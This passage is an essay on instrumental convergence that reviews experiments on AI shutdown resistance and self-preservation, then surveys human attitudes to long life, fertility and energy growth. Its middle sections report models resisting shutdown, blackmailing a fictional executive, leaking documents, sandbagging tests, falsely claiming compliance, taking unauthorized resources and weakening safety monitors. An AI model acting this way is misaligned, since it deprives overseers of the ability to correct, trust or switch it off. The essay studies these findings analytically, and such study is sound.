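The natural reply is that Ronya made her mistake on Monday. A critic on the forum LessWrong developed this reply using another character, Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal after the first day unless she presses a button. The critic argued that keeping the goal is a necessary means to painting the wall, so Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button.

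Southan and colleagues anticipated this and call it the delay objection. They accept that an agent normally shouldn't deprive itself of means it will need later. If Marian threw away her paintbrush on the first day, she would want to paint on the second and be unable to. But they treat the goal as an exception, because an agent that throws away its goal isn't left wanting something it can't get.

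Other critics put the disagreement in mathematical terms. Let $V_0$ measure how good a state is by the goal the agent has now, and $V_t$ how good it is by whatever goal the agent has at time $t$. An agent could try to maximize either of these sums over the states $s_t$ that it passes through:

$$\sum_t V_0(s_t) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \sum_t V_t(s_t)$$

With the first sum, Marian presses the button, because an unpainted wall counts as a failure by her present goal. With the second, she has no reason to protect her goal and might do better to replace it with an easier one, such as leaving the wall as it is. Southan replied that the argument doesn't depend on either sum, and that its conclusion is only that changing goals would not be instrumentally irrational, not that agents will change them. Another critic, Seth Herd, suspected a contradiction, because a goal that an agent doesn't care about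 achieving is hardly a goal in the ordinary sense.

The critics seem right about the agents that Gallow and Tarsney describe. An expected-utility maximizer ranks future outcomes by its present goal, so it will normally protect that goal. Tarsney even assumes that his agents are certain their goals won't change. But the argument does show that an agent protects its goal because it values the future in a particular way, and that having a goal and choosing good means to it isn't enough. A teenager who wants to become a professional footballer may practise every day and then lose interest at nineteen, without ever having planned badly. An intelligence with goals like this could spend a million years wanting to survive and then stop wanting to.

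Southan concedes that keeping a goal is usually useful, and that a superintelligence might protect its goals for reasons other than instrumental rationality. One critic expects people to build machines that protect their own goals, because humans roughly do this and nobody has a good plan for making very useful machines that don't.

### What does it mean to promote a goal?

Sharadin raises a more general doubt in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. Bostrom and others who argue that survival and resources promote almost any goal need an account of what promoting a goal is. On one kind of account, an action promotes a goal if it makes success more probable; on another, promotion depends on how well the action fits the goal. Sharadin argues that neither supports the alarming conclusions, and that accepting either weakens the case for them. He concludes that "we needn't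 be scared", at least by arguments from instrumental convergence.

On the first account, at least, whether an action promotes a goal depends on what else the agent might have done. Buying one lottery ticket makes getting rich more probable than buying none, but less probable than buying two. This is a difficulty for the informal statement of the thesis, but it seems less serious for Tarsney's version, which compares the expected utility of the agent's actual options and does not need a separate idea of promotion.

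### Real goals are not random draws

Gallow and Tarsney use random goals to represent our ignorance, and neither claims that real agents get their goals at random. Gallow sets aside, for the sake of argument, the possibility that an AI trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than to want any other particular thing. Tarsney allows that future machines may predictably have values that make them disinclined to seek power.

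Randomly chosen goals are the wrong model for evolved beings. An animal with random desires would be as likely to step off a cliff as to step back, and would leave few descendants. Assuming random goals therefore greatly underestimates how much evolved beings want to survive in the near term, and overestimates how much they care about distant galaxies, which made no difference to their ancestors. Upbringing narrows the range of goals further, because children learn what to want from people whose own goals are already specific and mostly local.

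People also choose which goals to give machines, though training doesn't always produce the goals they intended. Thorstad argues that a model trained on writing from nearly every area of human knowledge is much less likely to acquire a bizarre goal than a simple program trained on one game. Training on long tasks may teach a machine to keep itself running, but training it to stop on request may teach it to stop.

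A modest bias in an agent's desires can outweigh the effect of rationality. Suppose Sia can either switch itself off or stay on and pick one of nine projects, and that its desires follow a bell curve. With random desires, it switches itself off 10% of the time. If training makes being off more attractive by three standard deviations, that rises to about 90%. If evolution had instead made being off less attractive by the same amount, Sia would switch itself off in about one in 25,000 cases.

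Assuming randomly chosen goals is still useful if training is unreliable. Tarsney studies default tendencies because designers may find it hard to be very confident, before releasing a new agent, that its training has removed them. These tendencies matter little if designers can shape the agent's goals well. But even if they can't, the remaining errors are unlikely to be random, because they will depend on the examples and rewards the designers used.

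## How AI systems behave when faced with shutdown or scarcity

Real AI systems get their tendencies from training, so researchers have begun to test whether they avoid shutdown. Most tests use large language models, which learn to continue a piece of writing by training on large amounts of text. Companies then train them further to follow instructions. Researchers call a model an agent if it can also act, for example by running programs or sending emails.

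An agent might ignore an order to shut down because it can't finish its task when it is off, as Omohundro and Bostrom's argument implies. It may also value its own survival, regardless of its task. It may be imitating the machines in human stories, which often resist being unplugged. Or it may have misunderstood which of two conflicting instructions to follow. The reason matters because an agent that values survival for itself might try to keep running after all its work is done, while the other explanations give it little reason to.

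### An order to stop halfway through

The best-known experiment, described in Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), comes from the nonprofit Palisade Research. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues asked thirteen models to solve a series of maths problems. The models had to run a command to get each new problem, and partway through they received a warning that the next use of the command would shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it went on to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

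When the researchers told the models to allow the shutdown, GPT-5 stopped resisting and o3's rate fell to only 2% of runs, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72%. Grok 4's rate also fell to 2% when the researchers said that the shutdown should take priority over any other instruction.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind ran a similar experiment on Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and the smaller o4-mini. All resistance stopped when they told the models that shutdown took priority over the maths and explained exactly how to allow it. It didn't return when they said they would wipe the model and replace it with a newer one. The models also complied in every run when the shutdown request came after they had handed in their answers, even without the clearer instructions. That test covered 1,000 runs with Gemini and 500 with each of the others.

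This is good evidence that a desire to survive did not cause the resistance. A model that valued its own survival would have had just as much reason to avoid shutdown after handing in its answers, and more reason if it expected to be wiped. Palisade's researchers don't attribute the resistance to such a desire either, and they titled their paper *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs*.

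It is harder to tell whether the models were confused or deliberately put the task first, because an unclear instruction leaves a model to weigh finishing the task against allowing shutdown. Omohundro could fairly say that an agent which avoids shutdown to finish its maths is doing what he predicted. But rewording an instruction would not persuade his chess robot to let somebody unplug it. If a model accepts shutdown when the person giving the task makes it the higher priority, the tendency is much easier to control than the one he feared.

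Thorstad adds that the maths task put nobody in danger and that most of the cases of resistance came from one model. He is therefore reluctant to infer much about whether agents would resist shutdown when they were about to cause a catastrophe.

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, tested newer models with less room for confusion. They inserted a request to stop into 150 recordings of agents doing programming work and observed what the agent did next. The agent could check a digital signature to verify whether the request came from its operator. Testing seven models on each recording, with six kinds of request and ten insertion points, gave 63,000 tests.

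The models failed to comply in 0.8%, 1.4% and 3.6% of tests on the three collections of recordings. Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol failed to comply in at most 0.3% of tests on any collection. The highest rate was 11.7%, for Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B on a set of command-line tasks.

In a smaller experiment without the signature check, Qwen's rate on those tasks rose to 47.5%, and Fable 5's rose from zero to 23%. Some of this may have been sensible caution about an order whose source the models couldn't verify. When the researchers hid a fake order to stop in a file the agent was reading, Fable 5 obeyed in 1 of 32 tests, while Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed in 26.

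The agents' stated reasons suggest a mixture of caution, persistence and confusion. On the command-line tasks, agents called the request suspicious in 39% of non-compliant replies and put the task first in 22%. In another collection, drawn from conversations with real developers, agents agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone in 18.5% of non-compliant replies. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 treated a warning about its budget as a reason to hurry, writing, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Agents were most likely to comply when told that the customer had cancelled the task, as one would expect if they stay on only to finish their work.

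Biyani and colleagues tested only goals that came from the agent's instructions, so an agent with a hidden goal from its training might behave differently. An agent that talked its operator out of sending the order would also have passed the test.

### Blackmail at a fictional company

*Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 study by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tested 16 models in a much more dramatic scenario. Each model managed the emails of a fictional company and read in them that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. The researchers wrote the scenario so that blackmail seemed to be the only way to prevent the replacement.

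In one version, they also gave the model a goal, to serve American interests, which the company was about to abandon. In another, they gave it no goal and said that its replacement would have the same priorities and do the job better. They also ran an experiment in which the company was abandoning the model's goal but guaranteed to keep the model. There, the temptation was to leak secret documents to a rival that shared the goal. Each model went through each version 100 times, with these results for six of them:

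| Model | Blackmail, with replacement and a conflict over goals | Blackmail, with replacement only | Leak, with a conflict over goals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 44% |

When there was neither a replacement nor a conflict over goals, no model blackmailed anyone, and there was a single leak.

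GPT-4.1 behaved much as Bostrom's argument predicts. It used blackmail when its replacement would have abandoned its goal, but never when the replacement would have continued the same work. It also leaked documents to serve its goal when its own future was safe.

Claude Opus 4's behavior is harder to explain in this way. It resorted to blackmail in 86% of runs, even though an agent that only wanted the job done should have welcomed a better system with the same priorities. Some models wrote that "self-preservation is critical". Others expressed doubt that the new system had the same priorities, or distrust of the executive because of the affair. Anthropic suspected that the behavior came from a combination of a desire for self-preservation, bad reasoning about what the company needed and distrust of the set-up.

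Confusion about instructions can't be the whole explanation. Several models wrote that what they were about to do was unethical and then did it. When told not to use anyone's personal affairs as leverage, Claude Opus 4 still resorted to blackmail 37% of the time, down from 96% without that instruction.

Imitation is a more plausible explanation. The scenario's secret affair, ruthless executive and machine due to be shut down within hours resemble a thriller plot, and a program trained to continue stories might continue this one in the usual way. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to decide first whether it was in a test or a real situation. It used blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it labeled the situation real and 6.5% of those in which it labeled it a test. So it probably wasn't just producing the drama that the examiners seemed to want. It could still have been imitating a thriller,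 because characters in thrillers also think their situation is real.

The researchers had also rewritten the story repeatedly to make two Claude models misbehave more. The percentages therefore show what these models can do under heavy pressure, and are a poor guide to how often an AI assistant would misbehave in ordinary office work.

### Learning from stories

Anthropic now favours imitation as the main explanation. According to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026), the company blames "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation".

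*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that the problem had already surfaced while Anthropic was training the Claude 4 models. To correct it, The Jerusalem Post reports, the company trained new models on fiction in which AIs behave admirably under stress, documents about the principles it wants Claude to follow, and thousands of examples of ethical choices in difficult situations. Combining examples with explanations of the principles worked better than using examples alone. Starting with Claude Haiku 4.5, the models stopped using blackmail in these tests.

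Training can make a model accept its replacement, at least in situations like those tested. This is weaker evidence about why models resist replacement, because training could correct that behavior even if training didn't cause it.

Training can teach a model to argue for its own survival. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained models on short answers that treated a model's continued operation as worth preserving. One answer said that the model was not biologically alive, but that shutting it down would lose unfinished work and what it had learned about its user. The researchers then tested the trained models in 36 longer conversations about shutdown, replacement and similar threats, and another model scored how strongly they tried to preserve themselves. One conversation that scored 8 out of 10 contained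 a clear plea for survival but no refusal or deception. Because the models had learned to argue this way from examples, their behaviour does not show that they had worked out for themselves that survival is useful.

### Resisting replacement for whose sake?

Developers can train against blackmail because it is easy to recognise, but biased advice is harder to spot. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 23 models whether a company should replace its AI system with one that scored up to 5 percentage points better. Each model answered twice about the same scores, once in the role of the old system and once in the role of the new one. In more than 40% of the 1,000 cases, thirteen of the models recommended keeping the old system when in its role and installing the new one when in that role.

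A model could score 100% on this test without any fear of being replaced, simply by arguing for whichever side it was given, as a lawyer does. The researchers partly answered this objection by asking the models to judge the same cases as outsiders. The models' decisions as outsiders were close to their decisions in the role of the new system. The most biased models departed from their outsider judgments mainly in the role of the old system, so they were resisting replacement more than promoting themselves in general. They could still have been playing the part of an employee who is about to lose his job.

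One version of Qwen favoured itself over a new system in 77% of cases. This fell to 68% when the prompt described the new system as a further-trained version of the old one, and rose to 81% when the prompt mentioned a competitor. The results loosely fit Bostrom's suggestion that a machine might not try to preserve a particular body if something with the same goal carried on. They are also consistent with the model having learned the pattern from its training text, which contains a great deal about human families and rivals.

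Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured itself in only 3.5% of cases. In a further test that used real products and their published scores, it usually agreed to let other models replace it, including some with lower scores. If it has any desire to survive, that desire is very weak. Migliarini and colleagues suspect that its training went too far and made it defer to any proposed replacement.

These were only opinions, but an agent with tools can also act. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 agents in scenarios where a simulated person left each one to make a decision about itself. In one scenario, an agent at a hospital pharmacy has to report its own faulty dose checks, knowing that the report will get it deactivated. Agents objected, stalled, deceived or interfered in 26.4% of 6,944 runs, and in most of those runs the necessary step never happened. The rates ranged from 4% for Google's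 Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for its older Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Claude Haiku 5.5 had a rate of 61%, although Anthropic's models had by then stopped using blackmail. It mostly argued and delayed, and hardly ever deceived anyone or interfered. In 43% of its cases, it handed the decision back to the person. The researchers count this as delay because the person had already delegated the decision, but they accept that it can be reasonable. Many people would want an assistant to check with them before deleting itself.

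The researchers also tried to separate the agents' reasons for resisting. With every pressure on the agent turned up, agents resisted mainly over their own fate in 10% of runs and mainly over the task in 12%. When the researchers replaced permanent deletion with a restricted mode, resistance over the agent's own fate fell to 3%, while resistance over the task stayed at 12%. When they instead made sure that the work would get done without the agent, resistance over the task fell to about 6%, and resistance over the agent's own fate didn't change. Concern for the task and concern for survival seem to be partly separate in these models, and unfinished work doesn't account for all their resistance.

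Agents also deliberately gave wrong answers on a short knowledge test more often when a high score would lead to their deletion. They did so in 24% of runs, compared with 5% when the score had no consequences.

But some apparent self-preservation is for somebody else's benefit. When the researchers asked a coding agent to uninstall itself and delete its memory, it resisted in 10% of runs, compared with 54% when the memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. Agents that had to cut costs protected an ordinary program at least as often as themselves.

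These results are the best evidence so far that some models act as if they value their own survival. They don't show whether the models learned to do so from stories. Qwen 3.8 27B's written reasoning kept referring to the goal the researchers had given it, which looked more like playing a role than protecting itself. Its reasoning also described the situation as probably a test in 98% of the runs for which the researchers had that reasoning, and the model resisted in almost half of them. The distinction between playing a role and self-protection may matter little to someone trying to switch off a machine, because a machine playing a role can do the same damage as one trying to survive.

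### When resources run short

Tests of how agents treat resources are rarer. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven office jobs in which something was usually in short supply, such as money, computing time or time before a machine shut down. Each job had an official procedure and a shortcut. For example, an agent whose department had overspent could ask for more money or take some from another team without permission. Each model did eight versions of each job, three times each, for a total of 1,680 runs.

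Agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for two thirds of these runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. The official procedure almost always worked, and when it did, agents seldom broke the rules. When the researchers blocked it, so that only the shortcut would finish the job, the rate rose from 2% to 18%. Stressing how critical the job was didn't change the rate, and adding existential language barely changed it. Agents also took a permitted shortcut less often when it wouldn't help with the job.

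So these agents sometimes seized resources as a means to an end, as Omohundro expected, but they took modest amounts. In one run, the Chinese model GLM-5.1 was working for a department that was 500 credits short. It took exactly that amount from another team and left the finance department to sort it out later. An agent trying to get as much as it could would have had no reason to stop at 500. GPT-5.5 faced the same shortage, reported it and left the job unfinished.

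Agents may be more reluctant to give up resources than to stop running. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, agents resisted in 69% of runs when asked to give up computing power or access to systems. This was the highest rate for any kind of decision, well above the rate for decisions about accepting shutdown. But resisting the loss of resources is different from seeking more of them. An agent that tries to keep its access may only be trying to continue its current job, and nobody in these tests offered agents more than they could use.

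### Agents that did real damage

Companies have also reported misconduct outside their simulations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, from September 2026, covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems. The models were taking security tests and had been told that their environment was simulated, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted signs that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide what they had done. Because their task was to attack computers, their behavior can be explained without a desire to survive.

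A case at OpenAI is less clear. The company described two occasions on which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, October 2026). One of the agents then falsely denied it. OpenAI said this might be harmless over-persistence, but it had no satisfying explanation. An agent with the goal of surviving would have a reason to weaken the monitoring, since people who can't see what it is doing are less likely to correct it or switch it off. But an agent trying to finish a task quickly might do the same because the monitoring was in its way.

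An experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests how to tell whether agents interfere with monitoring to protect themselves or because it slows them down. They asked agents to label examples for training a lie detector. The agents labeled deceptive examples as honest in 21% of runs when the detector would monitor them, and in 7% when it would monitor another agent or a human employee. If OpenAI's agents were protecting themselves, they should likewise interfere more with monitoring of their own work than with other obstacles that slow them down equally.

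### Natural selection or breeding

AIs could also acquire a drive to survive through selection, without getting it from stories or from reasoning about goals. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that natural selection would favour self-interested AIs. AIs vary, and people copy some and abandon others. Hendrycks expected competition between companies and between armies to favour AIs that were good at gaining influence and staying in use. As with Hanson's colonists, a few selfish ones might be enough to start this process.

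The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied that people breed AIs much as farmers breed domestic animals. Developers choose which models to copy, and they can choose obedient ones. Boudry and Friederich accept that AIs could become very dangerous if they went feral and reproduced without human supervision.

Their comparison fits the present situation better than Hendrycks's does, and if anything it understates how much language models differ from animals. A lamb has to live long enough to breed, so even very tame sheep run from wolves. A language model doesn't have to keep a conversation going to be copied. People end millions of conversations every day, and the company keeps running the model as long as customers like it. A model that fought its replacement would be more likely to end up back in training, as Claude Opus 4's successors did after the blackmail tests, than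 to multiply.

But breeders can select only for what they notice. In 35% of the self-preservation cases that Zhang and colleagues found, the agent promised to take the necessary step and never did, and in another 9% it falsely claimed to have taken it. A developer who read only the conversations would have thought these agents were obedient. Customers may also prefer an agent that doesn't give up easily. Breeding could therefore favour politeness and persistence without removing a tendency to resist shutdown, and the resistance would be harder to see.

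### After the work is done

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, no conversation lasted more than 20 turns, and only one deployment at one organisation was at stake. An agent with the goal of surviving for a few days would have behaved the same way as one with the goal of surviving indefinitely.

Researchers could test whether an agent values survival for itself or only as a means of finishing its task by giving it a task with a definite end and then offering it more time. An agent that wanted only to finish would have no use for the extra time, while one that valued survival for itself would give something up to get it. The closest test so far is Rajamanoharan and Nanda's experiment in which the shutdown came after the maths, and all three models let themselves be switched off. They weren't giving up much, though, since they had no reason to think that anyone would delete them permanently.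 Repeating the experiment with permanent deletion at the end would be more informative.

A similar test for resources would offer an agent much more than its task required. These experiments don't show whether an agent that takes 500 credits would take the resources of a planet or a galaxy.

The 16 or 23 models also learned from much the same books and websites, nearly all written by people, so they should not be counted as that many independent intelligences that each discovered the value of survival. If the models resist replacement because people do, their agreement is evidence about human attitudes to death and only weak evidence about what intelligence in general would want.

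## Whether human beings want endless life and endless growth

If AI systems learned their attitude to shutdown from human writing, it makes sense to look at what humans want. Humans are also the only technological species anyone has been able to study. One species is a very small sample, but humans have had modern medicine and cheap energy for several generations, and researchers can survey them about what they want.

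### How long people say they want to live

Pew Research Center's *Living to 120 and Beyond* (2013) asked 2,012 American adults by telephone, "If you had your choice, how long would you like to live?" The median answer was 90, about 11 years above American life expectancy at the time, and only 4% named an age above 120. Asked later in the call about medical treatments that would slow ageing and let the average person live to at least 120, 38% said they would want them and 56% said they wouldn't. But 68% thought most other people would want them, so either people misjudge what others want or some were reluctant to admit what they wanted themselves.

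Some people may have refused the treatments out of concern for society. Two thirds of the sample expected longer lives to strain natural resources. Of those who thought the treatments would be bad for society, 13% wanted them, compared with 71% of those who thought the treatments would be good for society.

Twelve years later, the answers had hardly changed. Pew Research Center's *On average, Americans want to live until they're 91* (2025) reports a survey that asked 8,750 adults, mostly online, almost the same question. The median was again 90, and 7% named an age of 120 or more. The average fell from 103 to 91, probably because the 2025 survey accepted no answer above 200. In 2013, a few people who named enormous ages could have pulled the average up.

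In 2013, 19% of younger adults wanted to live to no more than 78, compared with 6% of those aged 65 and older. Some of the older group had already passed 78, but the gap also suggests that the age people hope to reach rises as they approach it. Someone might want to live to 85 when she is 25 and to 95 when she is 84, without ever wanting to live forever. She would resemble an agent that discounts the future and keeps wanting the next few years.

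### When the extra years are healthy

People asked whether they want to live to 120 may imagine spending forty of those years in a nursing home. Donner, Fortney and colleagues (2016), in *Great Desire for Extended Life and Health amongst the American Public*, suspected that this explained most of the refusals. They asked 1,000 Americans to choose between living to 85, to 120, to 150 or indefinitely. When promised a youthful mind or a youthful body but not both, 65% chose 85. When promised both, 20% chose 85 and 42% chose to live indefinitely. The effect was smaller when they repeated the survey with 1,500 other people: 74% wanted to reach at least 120 if their health was guaranteed, and 57% wanted to without that guarantee.

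Other surveys have asked about endless life on different terms. Theos/Faraday's *Scientific Immortality* (2022) asked 5,153 people in Britain whether they would like to live forever if scientists could engineer it. YouGov's *Will it be possible to live forever?* asked Britons about living forever at whatever age they liked, with their minds intact. Barnett and Helphrey's *Who wants to live forever?* (2021) asked 911 adults, nearly two thirds of them young, about a hypothetical pill that would keep them alive forever at their present age. Futurism's *Only One Third of US Adults Would Take an Immortality Pill* reports their answers.

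| Survey | Offer | Would live forever | Would not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theos/Faraday | Endless life, engineered by scientists | 19% | 60% |
| Barnett and Helphrey | Endless life at one's present age | 33% | 42% |
| YouGov | Endless life at an age of one's choice, with a sound mind | 41% | 42% |
| Donner and colleagues | 85, 120, 150 or unlimited years, with a youthful mind and body | 42% | 58% |

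More people accept when the terms are better, but even the best offer doesn't attract a majority. The samples also differ, so the table can't separate the effect of the terms. The word "forever" may put off people who take it to mean they could never change their minds. Some answers are not very consistent. In *Swiss public attitudes to human cryopreservation*, slightly more people ticked living indefinitely than ticked an extra hundred youthful years.

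Guaranteed health made much less difference in Singapore. Rosenthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Life aspirations, risk-benefit perceptions, and public acceptance of candidate gerotherapeutic medications*, analysed how long 2,003 adults in a door-to-door survey would want to live if they could keep their best physical and mental health forever. About 65% chose between 60 and 90 years, and only about 8% wanted more than 120. The researchers suspect a cultural difference, and cite earlier evidence that people in East Asia want shorter lives than Westerners do. The answer options probably mattered too, because Americans who wanted to live to 100 in good health had to choose either 85 or 120, whereas Singaporeans could choose 90 to 120.

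People may also want a longer life without being willing to give up much for it. McKeever (2026), in *Exclusive Survey Shows What Americans Would Give Up for a Longer Life*, reports that 61% of 1,000 Americans would stop their biological clock at a particular age if they could. But only a third would give up alcohol for ten more healthy years, 16% would retire later, and 15% would give up their favourite food. Nearly a fifth would give up nothing. The offer was hypothetical, so respondents didn't have to think hard about it. Still, their answers seem to conflict with Tipler's assumption that survival is our species' central motivation.

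### Whether an endless life is worth wanting

The people who turn down endless life may have good reason to. Williams (1973) argued in *The Makropulos case* that immortality "would be meaningless". The title comes from a play by Karel Čapek about Elina Makropulos, who at 42 takes an elixir that keeps her at that age. Three hundred years later she is bored, cold and indifferent to everything. She refuses another dose and dies.

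According to *Morality and the Human Condition* (2020), Williams held that death is normally bad for the person who dies but that immortality would be intolerable. Both claims rest on what he called categorical desires. Someone who expects to be alive next winter wants a warm coat, but the coat gives her no reason to live until winter. Her desire to see her daughter graduate does give her a reason to stay alive, so it is categorical. Williams thought death is bad because it frustrates such desires.

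Williams thought an endless life is worth wanting only if the person who lives it is the same person who wants it now, and only if it suits the aims she has now. If Elina's character stays the same, everything that could happen and matter to a woman like her will eventually have happened, and her categorical desires will run out. If her character keeps changing, she may never be bored. But the woman alive in a thousand years may care about nothing that Elina cares about today, so it is hard to see why Elina should want that woman's life.

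The philosopher John Martin Fischer replied in 1994 that immortality is not so bad. Some pleasures exhaust themselves. For example, a man who climbs a mountain to prove that he can has no need to climb it again. Others, such as food, music, sex and prayer, can go on giving pleasure as long as they don't come too often. Fischer saw no reason to expect an endless life to be absorbing at every moment, since nobody expects that of an ordinary one. He also pointed out that people change a great deal in a normal lifetime and don't usually mind, provided the changes come about in ways they can accept.

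Fischer seems right that an endless life need not be intolerable. Williams has to show that every possible endless life would become boring, so a single counterexample is enough for Fischer. But Fischer's reply doesn't give everybody a reason to want such a life. Williams could also ask whether a good lunch is a reason to be alive or only, like the coat, something nice to have if one is alive anyway. Boredom doesn't settle the matter either, because people can be bored and still want to go on living. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin begin a later paper with Susan Ertz's remark about such people, who long for immortality but "don't know what to do with themselves on a rainy Sunday afternoon".

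The Singapore survey offers a little evidence on categorical desires. People who still wanted to achieve more in life also wanted to live longer, as Williams would expect, but the effect was small. Together with age, sex, education and ethnicity, these ambitions explained only 4% of the variation in how long people wanted to live. Most of the answers covered a range of thirty years, which may have hidden part of the effect.

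### Minds that don't get bored, and families

Williams thinks people want to live for much the same reason that Bostrom thinks machines would. If they have a goal that lies in the future, they have a reason to still exist then. Elina is like the machine whose goal was to make a million paperclips, once it has made them, except that she is unhappy to have nothing left to do.

A machine whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi would never finish, and it would not get bored unless somebody designed it to. Boredom is presumably useful to animals because it makes them try something new, but a designer could leave it out. If the machine also protected its goal from change, as Bostrom expects, it would escape both halves of Williams's dilemma. The dilemma applies much better to minds like ours, which have many interests, use them up and acquire new ones. A mind like ours could avoid boredom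 by forgetting, and enjoy the same novel every thousand years, but neither Tipler nor Dyson would have been satisfied with that.

The dilemma also doesn't apply to a family or a species. Every child starts with fresh desires, and parents usually want their children to live even if the children will care about different things. So someone could agree with Williams about their own life and still want humanity to last forever, which is closer to what Tipler had in mind. The surveys covered only people's own lives, so they don't show how many people would want humanity to last forever. But a lineage survives only if each generation has enough children, and there is plenty of evidence about whether people do.

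### Fewer children

The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* gives the world's population an 80% chance of peaking this century, up from about 30% in the forecast a decade earlier. IISD's *Global Population to Peak This Century* reports that women now have 2.3 children on average, down from 3.3 in 1990. In more than half of all countries the average is below 2.1, roughly the number needed to keep a population steady where few children die. The UN expects the population to peak at 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

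Aris (2026) reports in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* that the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect population to peak much sooner, in 2056, and think worldwide fertility has already dropped below replacement. They expect only 9 billion people at the peak, according to the Chinese news report *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (红星新闻, 2026). They found fertility still falling in 219 countries and territories, with no clear sign of levelling off in any of them. Poorer and less educated people used to have many more children than others, but that difference is shrinking. The economists think very rich countries may eventually have the highest birth rates in the world, though still too low to replace their populations.

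At 1.5 children per woman, each generation would be about 70% as large as the one before, and 9 billion people would dwindle to a single couple in about 2,000 years. Birth rates could easily recover in that time, but a species could die out this way without anybody wanting it to.

These trends fit poorly with Tipler's Darwinian premise. Evolution gave people a desire for sex and a fondness for babies, and for most of history that was enough to produce descendants. Contraception let people have sex without having children, and many turned out to want very few children. Selection seems to have given us desires that used to keep our line going, but no strong general desire for it to continue. But low birth rates don't show that people want humanity to end. A couple with one child may hope that humanity lasts forever and assume that other people will have enough children to continue it.

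People also don't seem to want as much human life as possible. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* describes a survey in which 198 Britons chose between imaginary worlds. Most of them, 69%, preferred 2 million people who live to 100 over 64 million who live to 75, although the larger population would live 24 times as many years in total. The sample was small, and the preference for longer lives weakened once people in the imaginary worlds were already living to 150.

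### Growth in energy use

A smaller population can still use more energy. Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source*, drawing on the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026), reports that the world's energy supply grew by 1.7% in 2025 and passed 600 exajoules for the first time. That is an average of about 19 terawatts, or 2.3 kilowatts per person. Wind and solar power grew by 18%, but this mostly added to the energy people already used instead of replacing it, as coal and every other source also set records.

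The physicist Tom Murphy worked out where such growth would lead in *Galactic-Scale Energy* (2011). He chose a rate of 2.3% a year because it multiplies energy use by almost exactly ten every century. American energy use has grown faster than that, at about 2.9% a year since 1650, according to *Personal Energy Cubes*. Starting from a round 20 terawatts, the number of years until humanity uses a power $P$ is

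$$t = 100\,\log_{10}\!\left(\frac{P}{20\ \text{TW}}\right)$$

After 400 years, humanity would use more power than all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and the waste heat would heat the planet's surface nearly to the boiling point of water. The Sun emits about $3.8 \times 10^{14}$ terawatts, and humanity would need all of it after about 1,330 years. It would need the output of a hundred billion Suns, roughly a galaxy's worth, 1,100 years later.

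Murphy called his assumptions deeply flawed and said that this was the point. Changing the numbers a little doesn't change the result much. He started from 12 terawatts, which delays every date by only 22 years. At last year's actual growth rate of 1.7%, humanity would need the Sun's entire output in about 1,800 years.

The speed of light makes the last step impossible, just as it rules out endless population growth. Light that leaves today will have crossed only about a fortieth of the galaxy by the time humanity needs all of it. The limit applies to any civilization, however good its technology. Suppose that one spreads in all directions at the speed of light and uses everything behind its frontier. After $t$ years it controls a volume $V$ proportional to $t^3$, so its yearly growth rate is

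$$\frac{1}{V}\frac{dV}{dt} = \frac{3}{t}$$

This growth rate falls below 2.3% a year after 130 years, to 0.3% after 1,000 years and to 0.0003% after a million. So even Tipler's locusts would spend nearly all their history with almost no growth in percentage terms. Our present habit of growth is therefore little evidence of whether our descendants would take over the galaxy. Any civilization that got that far would have learned long before to live without 2% annual growth, so it would need some other reason to want more stars.

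It is also unclear how much more energy people want. Humanity came to use 600 exajoules because people wanted warm houses, cars and holidays, and many still have none of these. Rice University's *Global energy demand hits record high, raising new questions for energy policy* reports that demand grew by 2% outside the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, and by 1.1% inside it, largely because of the United States. If such wants had a natural limit, rich countries would probably reach it first, and their demand as a group is still growing. But a single year is weak evidence of a trend, and the IEA's *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources* (2026) found that world demand grew more slowly in 2025 than in 2024.

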